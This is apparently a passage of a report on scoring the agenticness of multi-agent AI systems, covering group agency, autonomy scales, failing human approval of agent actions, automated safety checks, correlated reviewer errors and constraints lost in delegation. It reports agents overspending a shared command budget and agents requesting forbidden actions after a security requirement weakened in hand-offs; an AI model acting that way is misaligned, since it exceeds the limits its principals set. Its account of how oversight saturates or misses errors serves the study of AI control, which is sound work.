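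How this result applies to language models depends on what the researcher's detailed model counts as part of an agent's policy. Developers usually fix a model's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs, before deploying it. If everything an agent reads counts as information, its policy never changes, so it is not a non-trivial agent, and neither is its group if the result's other conditions hold. If the agent's instructions count as part of its policy, new instructions change the policy, and the result no longer rules out a group agent.

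### Predicting countries as single agents

Few real groups will match a simpler model exactly, so Jørgensen and colleagues also tested how well such a model can predict a group. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute. Its citizens benefit from their own country's pollution up to a point, but suffer from the world's total pollution.

The researchers changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and worked out the resulting equilibrium, in which no citizen could do better by voting differently. They then tried to predict the same pollution levels from a model whose only agents were the five countries. They trained a neural network on 1,000 examples to translate changes in citizens' preferences into changes in countries' preferences, and tested it on 500 more. The table compares its average error with that of a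 baseline that always predicts the original pollution levels.

| Voting rule | Baseline error | Error with countries as agents | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 1.254 | 0.062 | 95.0% |
| Median | 1.248 | 0.142 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | –9.3% |

Under VCG (Vickrey–Clarke–Groves) voting, citizens report their preferences, with payments that give them a reason to be honest, and the country chooses the level with the greatest total benefit. Median voting picks the middle vote. Under a random dictator, the country sets its level according to the preferences of one randomly chosen citizen.

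The percentages measure how well a single-agent model predicts each country, not how agentic the country is. Under VCG voting, the countries are exact group agents because their citizens' utility functions add up to a utility function of the same form. The remaining error comes from the neural network's estimates, so the gap between 95.0% and 88.6% is not a difference in agency. Under a random dictator, each country pursues one coherent set of preferences in any given vote, those of the chosen citizen. The prediction fails because a different citizen may decide the next vote.

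A good fit is also easier to get than it looks. In the simpler model, country $c$ pollutes at the level

$$q_c = \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_c - \delta_c Q$$

where $Q$ is the world total, $\alpha_c$ reflects how much the country gains from its own pollution, and $\delta_c$ reflects how much it minds the total. Rearranging gives $\alpha_c = 2(q_c + \delta_c Q)$, so for any five pollution levels there are values of $\alpha_c$ that produce them exactly. The network could set these values using data on the citizens of all five countries. Its success with median voting therefore shows mainly that pollution follows citizens' preferences in a regular way. A stricter test would let each country's $\alpha_c$ depend only on its own citizens.

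The simulation cannot show a group exceeding its members on goal-directedness, because it treats every citizen as perfectly rational. A group could exceed less reliable members. Suppose three agents must choose between two actions, and each picks the one that serves the goal 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, a majority vote picks it about 90% of the time, so the group pursues the goal more consistently than any member does. But agents that run on the same model may make the same mistakes, and then voting helps much less.

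### Synergy among language-model agents

Jørgensen and colleagues suggest applying their test to groups of language-model agents but have not yet done so. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) experimented on such groups, using statistical measures of whether a group is more than a collection of individuals.

In Riedl's main experiments, ten OpenAI GPT-4.1 agents each guess a number, and their guesses have to add up to a hidden target. They cannot communicate or see one another's guesses, and they don't know the group's size. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If the target is 500 and all ten guess 60, the total is 600. If all ten then drop to 40, the total is 400, and the group can keep overshooting in both directions. To settle on the target, some agents have to adjust more than others.

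Riedl ran 200 groups of agents under each of three conditions. In the control condition, agents got only the rules of the game. In the second, each agent also got a persona, with details such as a name, an occupation and personality traits. The third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

Riedl then looked for synergy, which is information that several sources provide together but not separately. For example, if two people each toss a coin, neither coin by itself tells an observer whether the two match. One of Riedl's measures compares how well the group's current error predicts its next error with how well the individual guesses do:

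$$S = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) - \sum_{k} I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+1})$$

$V_t$ is the group's error in round $t$, $X_{k,t}$ is member $k$'s guess (measured from an equal share of the target), and $I$ is mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A positive $S$ means that the group's error carries more information about the next round than the sum of what each guess carries separately.

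Synergy was typically above zero in all three conditions, after correcting for bias and trends over time. This evidence comes from pooling many groups. Only about 3.5% of groups showed a significant result on their own, fewer than the 5% expected by chance, so this measure is a poor way to identify which groups have synergy.

The guesses of three agents, taken together, reliably predicted the group's next error only in groups whose agents had to think about the others. But adding the third agent barely improved the prediction over the best pair, so Riedl attributes the coordination to alignment between pairs. These agents also settled into the most distinct roles, but the three conditions did not differ significantly in how often groups reached the target. Across groups, neither synergy nor redundancy (the information that members duplicate) predicted success by itself, but groups with more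 of both did better.

Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models. Three showed strong evidence of synergy and succeeded about as often as GPT-4.1, while the smallest mostly failed to stop overshooting. Riedl does not claim that a group does better at this game than a single agent would. Synergy in this sense therefore differs from strong synergy, which means that a group performs at least as well as its best member.

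Synergy does not measure goal-directedness either. The control groups had synergy without stable coordination, and Riedl notes that similar patterns arise in simple processes such as contagion. A group can also be goal-directed with little synergy. If ten agents reliably did the same useful thing, each guess would carry much the same information, and $S$ would fall because the sum counts that information ten times. A researcher could apply Jørgensen and colleagues' test by changing the target during a game and checking whether the group adjusted as a single agent would. Riedl's agents all start with the group's goal, so even this test would not show a group acquiring a goal that its members lack, as the actor-critic pair does.

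### Scoring a group that has no goal of its own

The shop's ten agents would probably pass a causal test. If the owner replaced "increase repeat orders" with "increase the value of each order", the coordinator would write different tasks, the coders would build different features and the release agent would publish them. But the coordinator already pursues the owner's goal, so the group may be no more goal-directed than the coordinator alone. The personnel, finance and IT agents would probably fail the test, because a new goal for the finance agent could leave the other two working as before.

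Dung's rule would then leave those three agents with no group profile, but there is a good argument against applying it to groups. Suppose the three agents open accounts, pay salaries and grant access to buildings with no person approving any step. Their impact is then direct in Chan and colleagues' sense, whether or not they share a goal. List's strikers also have a joint effect without forming a group agent, and Jørgensen and colleagues point out that competing AI agents may use up a shared resource even though each acts rationally.

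Each of the three agents acts for a purpose, so an assessor can reasonably ask what they change together. A defender of Dung could reply that a storm also has large effects with no human in between and is not agentic, but no part of a storm has goals. The answer to the assessor's question describes the agents' combined impact, and calling that the agenticness of one larger agent would be a mistake.

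The argument extends to only some dimensions. Underspecification and goal complexity both concern how a system pursues a goal, so if the group has no goal, there is nothing to grade on either. Autonomy is less clear, because an assessor can check whether anyone directs the three agents, but a high score for the group may mean only that each agent works without direction.

Dropping the requirement of a common goal also makes it unclear again where the group ends. An assessor could keep adding unrelated agents until the group included every AI agent in the world and had an enormous combined impact. Arbel and colleagues' thin identity offers a practical limit, under which the assessor can include only agents that act for the same person or company. This boundary is enough for measuring combined impact, and it identifies someone who may have to answer for the harm. Assessing underspecification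 or goal complexity requires more, because two agents can work for the same company without sharing a goal.

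## Autonomy when agents supervise one another

Autonomy is the capacity to act without direction or control from a principal, so an autonomy score depends on who the principal is. A single assistant's principal is nearly always the person using it, and assessors rarely need to say so. In a group, a member's principal may be another agent, and the member's score then depends on whether the assessor counts supervision by other agents or only by people.

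### Two scales for autonomy

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade autonomy by what a system can do by itself and what it leaves to its principal.

| Level | What the system does | What the principal does |
|---|---|---|
| A.0 None | Acts only as the principal dictates | Everything else |
| A.1 Restricted | Carries out a single automated task | Directly oversees all other tasks |
| A.2 Partial | Carries out a range of automated tasks | Stays engaged, ready to take control at any time |
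| A.3 Intermediate | Performs most tasks independently | Provides input on critical decisions |
| A.4 High | Performs all tasks independently in certain circumstances | Oversees the system when those circumstances don't hold |
| A.5 Full | Performs all tasks | Nothing |

They do not treat A.5 as a target. It means the principal has lost control, which they would accept only for a well-aligned system with limited capabilities and fully contained effects.

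*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay by Feng, McDonald and Zhang, defines five levels by the role of the agent's user.

| Level | User's role | How the work proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user plans the work and calls on the agent for particular steps |
| L2 | Collaborator | Both plan and do the work, and the user can take over at any point |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks the user for advice |
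| L4 | Approver | The agent involves the user only when it is stuck or before a consequential action |
| L5 | Observer | The user can watch the agent and switch it off, but nothing else |

Feng and colleagues describe one agent working at each level on a question about the economic impact of generative AI, using the same model and tools throughout. At L1 it suggests search queries while the user does the research, and at L5 it delivers a finished report. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's upper levels also require ability, since an A.4 system must be able to perform all its tasks unaided in some circumstances. Levels with the same number on the two scales, such as L3 and A.3, are therefore not equivalent.

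Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, "human or AI". In their example, a person asks a chatbot a medical question, which the chatbot passes to a specialist medical agent. The person is the chatbot's user, and the chatbot is the medical agent's user. At L4, the user approves the agent's consequential actions, so the rating would stay the same if another agent replaced a person as the approver. A rating is therefore incomplete unless the assessor also records who the user is.

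### The nearest principal and any human

An assessor can measure the autonomy of member $i$ relative to its nearest principal $p_i$, the person or agent that directly gives it tasks and can stop it. This measure is $a(i, p_i)$. The assessor can also measure the member's autonomy relative to all humans, $a(i, H)$, by counting only the direction and control that people exercise.

A person's direction still counts if another agent passes it on. If the shop owner asked for a green checkout button and the coordinator relayed the request, the coder who made the button would be following a person's instruction. But the owner asked only for more repeat orders, so the coordinator came up with nearly everything in a coder's instructions.

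Suppose the shop's coordinator watches the coders' work and can take it over at any time. The release agent handles routine changes alone but asks the coordinator about anything that affects prices. The owner sets the goal, reads the weekly summary and would step in only if the summary revealed a problem. The scores on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale would be roughly as follows.

| | Nearest principal | Autonomy relative to nearest principal | Autonomy relative to any human |
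|---|---|---|---|
| Each coder | Coordinator | A.2 | A.4 |
| Release agent | Coordinator | A.3 | A.4 |
| Coordinator | Owner | A.4 | A.4 |
| Whole group | Owner | A.4 | A.4 |

In the third column, the group scores two levels higher than its coders but no higher than its coordinator, which is already at A.4. If one agent handles all of a group's contact with the principal and no other member can overrule it, the group will not outscore that agent in this column, because both receive the same direction from outside.

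The coders and the group score differently because the assessor draws the boundary in a different place for each. The coordinator's instructions come from outside a coder but from inside the group, so they lower the coder's score but not the group's.

### A group in which every member needs approval

Without the coordinator, the ten agents could supervise one another in a ring. Agent 1 sets tasks for agent 2, approves each of its actions and can take over its work. Agent 2 does the same for agent 3, and so on until agent 10, which supervises agent 1. The owner posts the goal where all the agents can read it, and no person approves anything.

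Each agent is at A.2 relative to its nearest principal, and the group is at A.4 relative to the owner:

$$\max_i \, a(i, p_i) = 2 \;<\; 4 = a(G, p_G)$$

By this measure, the group scores higher than any of its members. When autonomy is measured relative to any human, however, each member is also at A.4, so the group scores no higher than they do.

The human-relative measure is better for a regulator who wants to know how much control people have kept. The gap between 2 and 4 appears only because the agents in the ring supervise one another, not because any of them has become more capable. But anyone who inspected the agents one at a time would find ten closely supervised agents. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that agents at A.1 may need only periodic review, while those at A.4 may need continuous monitoring and a way to override them. A regulator who relied on the members' nearest-principal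 scores would probably monitor the ring too lightly.

To check whether a human controls an agent, an assessor can ask who approves the agent's actions, then who approves that approver's actions, and so on. The trail must end at a person, end at an agent whose actions no one approves, or return to an agent already on it. A human is in control only in the first case. Few developers would build a perfect ring in which each agent approves the next one's actions, but a decentralized group whose members must all agree before acting has a similar structure.

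### Certificates for agents and for groups

Feng and colleagues propose that a third party, such as a government agency or a nonprofit evaluator, issue autonomy certificates. A certificate would set the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, tools and environment. To get one, a developer would submit the agent with an "autonomy case", evidence that the agent acts at that level and no higher. The third party would also run its own tests. New tools or a new environment would require renewal.

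These certificates apply to individual agents, although Feng and colleagues expect them to help developers put groups together. A group of only L1 agents would wait for someone to assign tasks, while agents in an all-L5 group might exchange few messages and be hard to steer. Feng and colleagues think a mixture of levels, or many L2 agents, would be more useful.

All ten agents in the ring are L2 and could hold L2 certificates, even though no person collaborates with any of them. To prevent this, an issuer could specify the kind of user for which a certificate is valid and require renewal when an agent replaces a person as the user. It could also certify the group as a whole, treating the person who set the group's goal as the user.

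The "assisted evaluation" that Feng and colleagues propose would work for this unchanged. The agent first attempts a set of tasks with no help and is rated L5 if its success rate reaches a chosen threshold. Otherwise, the tester repeats the tasks with a user who gives approvals, then with one who also gives advice, and keeps adding involvement until the agent succeeds. If a tester ran the whole ring with one person on standby, the ring might well finish without that person and be rated L5. A single member tested alone would stop at its first request for approval and get a lower rating.

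### Many autonomous agents behind one person

A group can also score below all its members. Suppose the ten agents choose their own tasks and none supervises another. Each builds changes in a test environment and puts the finished ones in a queue. The owner must approve each change before it reaches the live site. An agent's job ends at the queue and no one intervenes before then, so each member is at L5. The group's job includes publishing, which requires the owner's approval, so the group is at L4. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, the members would be at A.4 and the group at A.3.

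This lower score is justified only if the owner's approval is a real check. Each extra agent adds changes to the queue, but the owner's attention stays the same. If ten agents each finish five changes a day, the owner has fifty to review. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) warns that oversight can saturate faster than people can intervene.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising AI agents makes people worse at it. People who approve one request after another stop paying close attention, and they tend to accept a system's suggestions even when these are wrong. They also lose skills they no longer practise, which leaves them less prepared to intervene when it matters most. Much of the support for this argument comes from older research on automation, and direct evidence about agents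 is still scarce. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most work on overseeing AI is conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks, and researchers have only begun to study what users do in real settings.

The largest published data on deployed agents come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which examined nearly a million actions that customers' agents took through the company's API. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the actions. That share was 87% for the simplest tasks but only 67% for highly complex ones, where agents have more room for error.

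The same researchers studied Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. New users let it act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed. This is plausible, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which produce more interruptions. The data are also limited because they cover only one company's models, Claude classified them, and some customers may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

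An experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) tested how well people review individual actions. The company hired 1,053 testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study, and replaced one permission request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers had none of their own work at stake, and Anthropic used the results to justify a change to its product, but the decline within sessions is what one would expect from Mitchell and colleagues' argument.

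In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, which by itself proves little because most requests are probably safe. They reject 39% of the plans it proposes, so they may think harder about a few large decisions than about many small ones. The shop owner might keep more control by reviewing a weekly plan than by approving fifty changes a day. This works only if the agents follow the plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which developers wrongly relied on a plan to predict what an agent would do.

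An assessor could test the owner's approval in a similar way, by adding harmful changes to the queue and making sure they could not go live. If the owner approved nearly all of them, the group would be A.3 by design but close to A.4 in practice.

### Whether supervision by AI counts

The poor results for human approval support an objection to scoring the ring at A.4. Supervision is useful because it stops mistakes, and an AI supervisor may stop more of them than a person would. The objection is that approval by a person therefore shouldn't lower a group's autonomy if approval by an agent doesn't.

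Anthropic's experiment provides some evidence for the objection. The company also ran the dangerous commands through an automated check, which blocked 937 of the 1,053, or 89%. The check blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, and the testers refused only 6 that the check had allowed. Requiring both approvals would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, so human approval would have added almost nothing. In August 2026 Anthropic began using the check in place of manual approval by default on most of its plans. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude consequently works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default.

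The check may work less well when dangers are harder to spot. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a stress test on ambiguous permission requests in which auto mode missed most of the risky actions.

Even a perfect AI supervisor would not make the ring less autonomous, because checks inside the ring make its work more reliable without giving anyone outside it more control. A regulator could reasonably judge the ring less dangerous than a group with no checks and still put both at A.4, as long as it recorded the checks separately.

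An AI supervisor does reduce human-relative autonomy when it enforces people's decisions or returns decisions to them. Anthropic's customers can specify actions that the check must never allow. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, and Claude can't make progress, approval returns to the user. The agents in the ring have only the owner's goal to enforce, so they make nearly every decision themselves.

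Kasirzadeh and Gabriel count such a check as external control, which in their framework includes direction from another AI system or a control mechanism. Feng and colleagues don't count the check as a user because it did not request the work, so replacing a person's approvals with the check raises the agent's level. If a coordinating agent had requested the work and applied the same check, that agent would be the user and the level would stay at L4. Two arrangements with the same amount of human control can therefore get different ratings.

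### Shared blind spots

How many mistakes the ring's checks catch depends partly on whether its agents overlook the same things. Suppose that three reviewers each miss 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, all three miss an error $0.1^3 = 0.1\%$ of the time. But suppose that half of each reviewer's misses, or 5% of all errors, are ones that none of them can detect. If $q$ is each reviewer's miss rate, $c$ is the share of errors that all of them are bound to miss, and their other misses are independent, then $k$ reviewers together miss

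$$c + (1 - c)\left(\frac{q - c}{1 - c}\right)^{k}$$

With $q = 0.10$, $c = 0.05$ and $k = 3$, the result is about 5.01%. Out of 10,000 errors, three independent reviewers would miss 10, while these three would miss about 501. Adding reviewers would hardly help, because even a hundred would still miss the 500 errors that none can detect.

This much overlap is realistic. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured how strongly errors were correlated among AI judges, models that choose the better of two responses. A correlation of 0 means no linear association, and 1 means that the judges err on exactly the same items. In the example above, the correlation between any two reviewers is about 0.47. For three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, each 91–93% accurate, the average was 0.56. Pairs of these models erred together 7.7 times as often as they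 would have if their errors were independent.

Hossain and colleagues convert the average correlation $\bar\rho$ among $n$ judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}$$

The three leading models together provide about as much independent evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges built from five smaller models, with an average correlation of 0.21, provide about as much as 3.5. These figures don't measure how often a panel's majority is right. When Hossain and colleagues added five of the weaker judges to six leading ones, the equivalent number of independent judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8, but the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone.

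It is less clear how much a group gains by using models from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accurate models make more similar errors, as do models from the same developer. Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference between leading models from different developers (0.42) and from the same one (0.40), but the 0.40 comes from only three models, all Google's.

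*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested review more directly by planting 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. A single review found between 20% and 40% of the errors on average, depending on the reviewer and its instructions, so a miss rate of 10% would be optimistic for this kind of work. Two reviews by Claude together found 42.7%. One review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%, but would have found about 64% if the two reviewers' misses had been independent.

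The mixed pair may have done better partly because GPT-5.4 was the stronger reviewer. Two GPT-5.4 reviews did nearly as well as the mixed pair, and the difference was not statistically significant. Song also matched the reviewers' findings to the planted errors with an automated program, without checking its accuracy by hand. Newer models may find more errors, but that alone would not make their remaining misses independent.

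A person is not necessarily an independent reviewer either. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers refused about 15% of the dangerous commands that the automated check blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed (6 of 116). Some commands were probably harder for both the testers and the check to recognise as dangerous. If the shop owner similarly tends to miss the same errors as the agents, requiring the owner's approval would lower the ring's autonomy score but might catch few additional errors.

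## Goal complexity and underspecification when tasks are divided

The shop owner's instruction to "increase repeat orders" is complex because it involves many subgoals, constraints and trade-offs, and underspecified because the owner gives no method. When a coordinator divides a task, each member gets an easier goal and more detailed instructions than the group received, so most members score lower than the group on both goal complexity and underspecification. Part of that gap results from how the coordinator split the work and is weak evidence of what the agents could do.

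### Levels and measures of goal complexity

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use six levels.

| Level | What the system does |
|---|---|
| GC.0 None | Pursues no goal, so it is not an agent |
| GC.1 Minimal | Pursues a single goal fairly directly |
| GC.2 Low | Pursues a single goal through a more complex sequence of actions |
| GC.3 Intermediate | Breaks a complex goal into subgoals and pursues them fairly directly |
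| GC.4 High | Breaks a complex goal into many subgoals, some of them hard, and must balance and sequence them to succeed |
| GC.5 Unbounded | Does all of this, generates its own goal structures without limit and interprets underspecified objectives |

Underspecification appears only at the top level of this scale, GC.5. The shop's group interprets a vague instruction but gets no credit for it, because GC.5 also requires generating goals without limit. This is a good reason to grade underspecification separately, as Chan and colleagues do.

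Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also suggest ways to measure goal complexity. An assessor could count the steps in the plan, which is also relevant to how far ahead a system can work, or the objectives that the system must trade off. A search drone, for example, has to cover as much ground as possible while saving energy and avoiding hazards. Constraints also add complexity, since "achieve X without letting Y happen" is harder than "achieve X". A more abstract measure is the length of the shortest description of the goal and the conditions for achieving it.

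These measures can disagree. A random list of 5,000 product codes to delete has no short description, but deleting them takes no judgement. The rules of Go fit on a page, but winning is very hard. Description length can also mislead when work is delegated, because a coder's page-long brief may describe a much easier job than the owner's three-word request. A fair comparison would need a description of everything the owner would accept as success, which nobody has written. Counting constraints is more practical, because an assessor can follow each one as the task is divided and see where it ends up.

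### From a broad goal to executable steps

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel explain complex goals through hierarchical planning, which arranges them into a strategic level for the broad goal, a tactical level for intermediate subgoals, and an operational level for sequences of actions. A planner keeps splitting tasks into subtasks until it can carry out each one directly.

The shop's strategic goal is to get more repeat orders. A tactical subgoal might be to set up a loyalty scheme. The operational tasks would then be to add a points balance to each customer's record, award points after each payment and show the balance at checkout. A single agent could work at all three levels. In the shop's group, the coordinator does the strategic work and most of the tactical work, and the coders do the rest.

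*MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the main agent in widely used products such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor can hand subtasks to sub-agents. Each sub-agent is responsible only for its own subtask, works in a separate context and has a short list of permitted tools. In *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026), where agents wrote computer-checked mathematical proofs, the coordinator chose each sub-agent's role, instructions, background notes, files and model. The sub-agent could act only on what the coordinator gave it and could not see the coordinator's conversation.

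How far a member's score falls depends on its brief. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) distinguishes atomic execution, in which an agent follows strict specifications for a narrow task, from open-ended delegation, in which it may break down an objective and pursue subgoals of its own. A coder is working at GC.1 if it only adds a field to a database, but might be at GC.3 if asked to build the whole loyalty scheme.

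Tomašev and colleagues also propose "contract-first decomposition", in which an agent may delegate a task only if someone can verify the result precisely, and otherwise has to divide the task further. For example, a coordinator could not delegate "design a scheme that customers will like" until it had divided the work into pieces that can be checked precisely, such as with automated tests. The rule makes delegation safer by keeping each member's job small, but this makes the members' scores an even worse guide to what the group is doing.

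Suppose the shop's coders work at GC.2 and the coordinator at GC.4. The group is also at GC.4 because it divides the owner's goal into many subgoals and has to balance them.

### Counting design choices

Chan and colleagues give no levels for underspecification, but an assessor could count the choices each agent makes. Suppose the work involves 1,000 design choices, from whether to have a loyalty scheme to the wording of a button.

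| | Choices settled |
|---|---|
| Owner | 10 |
| Coordinator | 190 |
| Each of the eight coders | 100 |
| Release agent | 0 |
| Whole group | 990 |

The group settles $190 + 8 \times 100 = 990$ choices, more than five times as many as the coordinator and almost ten times as many as any coder. The group still ranks above every member if the assessor weights choices by importance, even though some matter far more than others and the coordinator probably makes most of the important ones. With any positive weights, the group's total is the sum of its members' totals, so it exceeds the largest of them whenever at least two members settle something.

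This makes the result too easy to get. Two agents that each pick the colour of one button also settle more choices together than either does alone, but nobody would call the pair more agentic for that reason.

The difference looks smaller when measured as shares. If the 200 choices made by the owner and the coordinator are spread evenly across the coders, each coder receives 25 choices already made and makes the other 100 itself. That is 80% of the choices in its own part, compared with 99% for the group, so a coder has less freedom than the group but still does far more than follow instructions.

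### Whether underspecification belongs to the instruction

One objection is that underspecification is a property of the owner's instruction rather than of the group. "Increase repeat orders" leaves the same 990 choices open no matter who or what receives it.

Chan and colleagues' definition already deals with this, because they grade the degree to which a system "can accomplish a goal" without a concrete specification of how. The assessor gives the system a vague instruction and scores what it manages to do, so the calculator scores zero.

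But this answer also weakens the count of choices, which measures what each agent had to decide, not what it could have decided. The coders may run on the same model as the coordinator. If the owner gave one of them the three-word instruction and access to the whole site, it might settle all 990 choices by itself, only more slowly. It can't do that in the group, where it has a narrow brief and a test copy of the site. The gap would then come from how the agents were deployed and would not show that working together gave them an ability that none of them had alone.

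A more direct test is to give a system the same goal with less and less detail and see when it fails. In *The Specification Gap*, Chacón Sartori (2026) did something close to this with 51 programming tasks, each of which was to write a class, a unit of code whose functions share data. Either one agent wrote the whole class, or two agents each wrote half the functions without communicating and a program joined the halves. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model. The table gives the average share of tests that the code passed.

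| Detail in the instructions | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full documentation with worked examples | 88.6% | 58.2% |
| Full documentation without examples | 77.8% | 43.0% |
| Simplified descriptions | 66.0% | 36.5% |
| Function names and inputs only | 55.8% | 24.6% |

If passing half the tests counted as success, a single agent would succeed even with the least detailed instructions, while the pair would succeed only with the most detailed. The pair would therefore score lower on underspecification, even though it had to make just as many choices.

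The two halves often failed to fit together because each agent had to guess how the other would store the data. The count of 1,000 choices misses this problem because it is based on the assumption that exactly one agent settles each choice. When two agents settle the same choice in incompatible ways, the group has not settled it.

Chacón Sartori deliberately made the pair's task harder by hiding the code that set up the shared data, which the single agent could see. One member of the pair was also told to prefer lists and the other to prefer dictionaries, a different way of storing data. After a further experiment, Chacón Sartori attributed about 16 percentage points of the gap to the difficulty of coordinating and 11 to the missing information. When a third agent merged the two halves using the full documentation, the pass rate rose to 88.9%, about the same as for one agent. The third agent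 may simply have rewritten the class, since it had all the information it needed to do so.

Functions that share data are also unusually bad candidates for dividing. *When to Use Subagents* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that sub-agents tend to help when the parts of a task have few links between them, while a single agent often does better on tightly connected work. A loyalty scheme and a faster search page are less connected than two halves of a class, so the shop's group might lose much less by dividing the work.

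### When a group exceeds its coordinator

The coordinator has the highest goal complexity in the shop, so the group exceeds all its members only if it exceeds the coordinator. The group doesn't exceed the coordinator if the coordinator chooses the subgoals, knows how they depend on one another and resolves the conflicts between them, because everything that puts the group at GC.4 then puts the coordinator there too. Scoring the coordinator as it operates means including the coders, much as one would include another agent's tools, so its inability to build anything without them doesn't lower its score.

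Coordinators often don't know how the parts of a task were done. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes a personal assistant built from several agents, in which the coordinator receives only each sub-agent's result and not the reasoning behind it. This lets the coordinator keep a high-level view of a task whose details would not fit in its context. Tomašev and colleagues point out that delegation can also be recursive, so that one agent's whole job is to divide a task and find others to do the parts.

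Suppose the shop had three coordinators, for loyalty, delivery and the website, with no coordinator above them. Each knows its own plan and the few places where it connects to the others' plans. When free delivery becomes too expensive, the delivery coordinator tells the loyalty coordinator, which offers extra loyalty points instead. Each coordinator might be at GC.3, while the group balances many subgoals and reaches GC.4, even though no member understands the whole plan.

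Research on joint planning suggests that agents can divide a task without each planning all of it. *Agentifying Agentic AI* (Dignum and Dignum, 2025) says that each agent needs to know enough of the overall plan to tell which agents supply its input and which depend on its output. In the paper's example, one agent books a flight and another a hotel. If there are no flights home on the last day, the flight agent adds a day to the trip, and the hotel agent has to extend the booking or find another hotel. Neither has to plan the whole trip, but each has to know that its dates affect the other. An assessor could test for this awareness by making one part of a plan impossible and checking whether the other agents adjust, which they won't do if their parts fit only by luck.

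A group might also handle more constraints than any one agent could by dividing them among its members. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) reports that all 15 models tested stopped performing reliably beyond five or six simultaneous constraints. If eight coders had five constraints each, the group would be working under forty in total.

Sharing out the constraints is not enough by itself, however. If an agent meets each constraint 95% of the time, and its failures are independent, it meets all of a set of twenty about 36% of the time. Four agents with five constraints each do no better:

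$$(0.95^5)^4 = 0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

Dividing a task helps the group only if an agent meets each constraint more reliably when it has fewer of them, or if the group checks each part separately and redoes the parts that fail. Even then, it helps only with constraints that apply to a single part.

### Constraints that no subtask contains

A coordinator sometimes has a requirement but fails to pass it on. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that build other agents, measured this using the field names that a finished program had to contain. The coding sub-agent saw only what the coordinator wrote to it. In 29 of 292 builds (9.9%), the coordinator had a required name but never sent it to the sub-agent. The true rate is probably higher, because the benchmark counted a name sent after the sub-agent had written the code as the sub-agent's error.

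A requirement can also reach the next agent in a weaker form. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a reviewer who finds that a document lacks the security approval needed to send it to a supplier. In the hand-off message, the approval becomes a formality to complete later, and the next agent mentions it but still asks to send the document. In the paper's simulations, 97.2% of such requirements lost their force after several rounds of summarising. Restoring the full description in a set of damaged messages cut forbidden actions from 85.2% to zero.

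Better messages don't solve every case. Suppose the owner says that no customer may get more than 20% off. Three coders build a loyalty discount, a birthday discount and a discount for reordering, each worth 10%. Each coder respects the limit, and any two discounts add up to exactly 20%, but a customer who qualifies for all three gets 30% off. Testing the discounts one at a time or in pairs would not reveal the problem. *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) proves more generally that however large the sets of constraints an assessor checks, there are cases where every set of that size is consistent but the whole is not.

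Heng also tested three agents that shared a budget of 20 commands. The agents had good reasons for each command, but they overspent in all five runs. When they could see the running total, they still overspent in four out of five. The overspending stopped only when the software refused the 21st command. Five runs are very few, but the underlying problem doesn't depend on them. If a shared budget has 10 units left, two agents can each check it, see enough for a purchase of 6, and together spend 12.

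Heng recommends giving every constraint that spans several agents an owner with the power to enforce it. In the shop, the checkout software could calculate the total discount and cap it at 20%. The coordinator could instead limit each discount to 6%, which is safe but rules out a single 20% offer. A coordinator also has only a partial view, so having one isn't enough by itself. It can do the job if it holds the shared figures and the other agents have to go through it.

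*AutoSwarm* (Li, Li and Huang, 2026) builds a similar check into the way agents write tasks for one another. Each task states its scope, the expected output, the conditions for accepting that output and which requirement of the larger task it serves. The supervising agent checks the larger task's requirements again when it combines the results. This could catch the 30% discount if the owner's limit was among those requirements. It would be less likely to catch a problem the owner never thought to mention, such as customers resenting daily reminders.

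### Whether a group that drops constraints has a simpler goal

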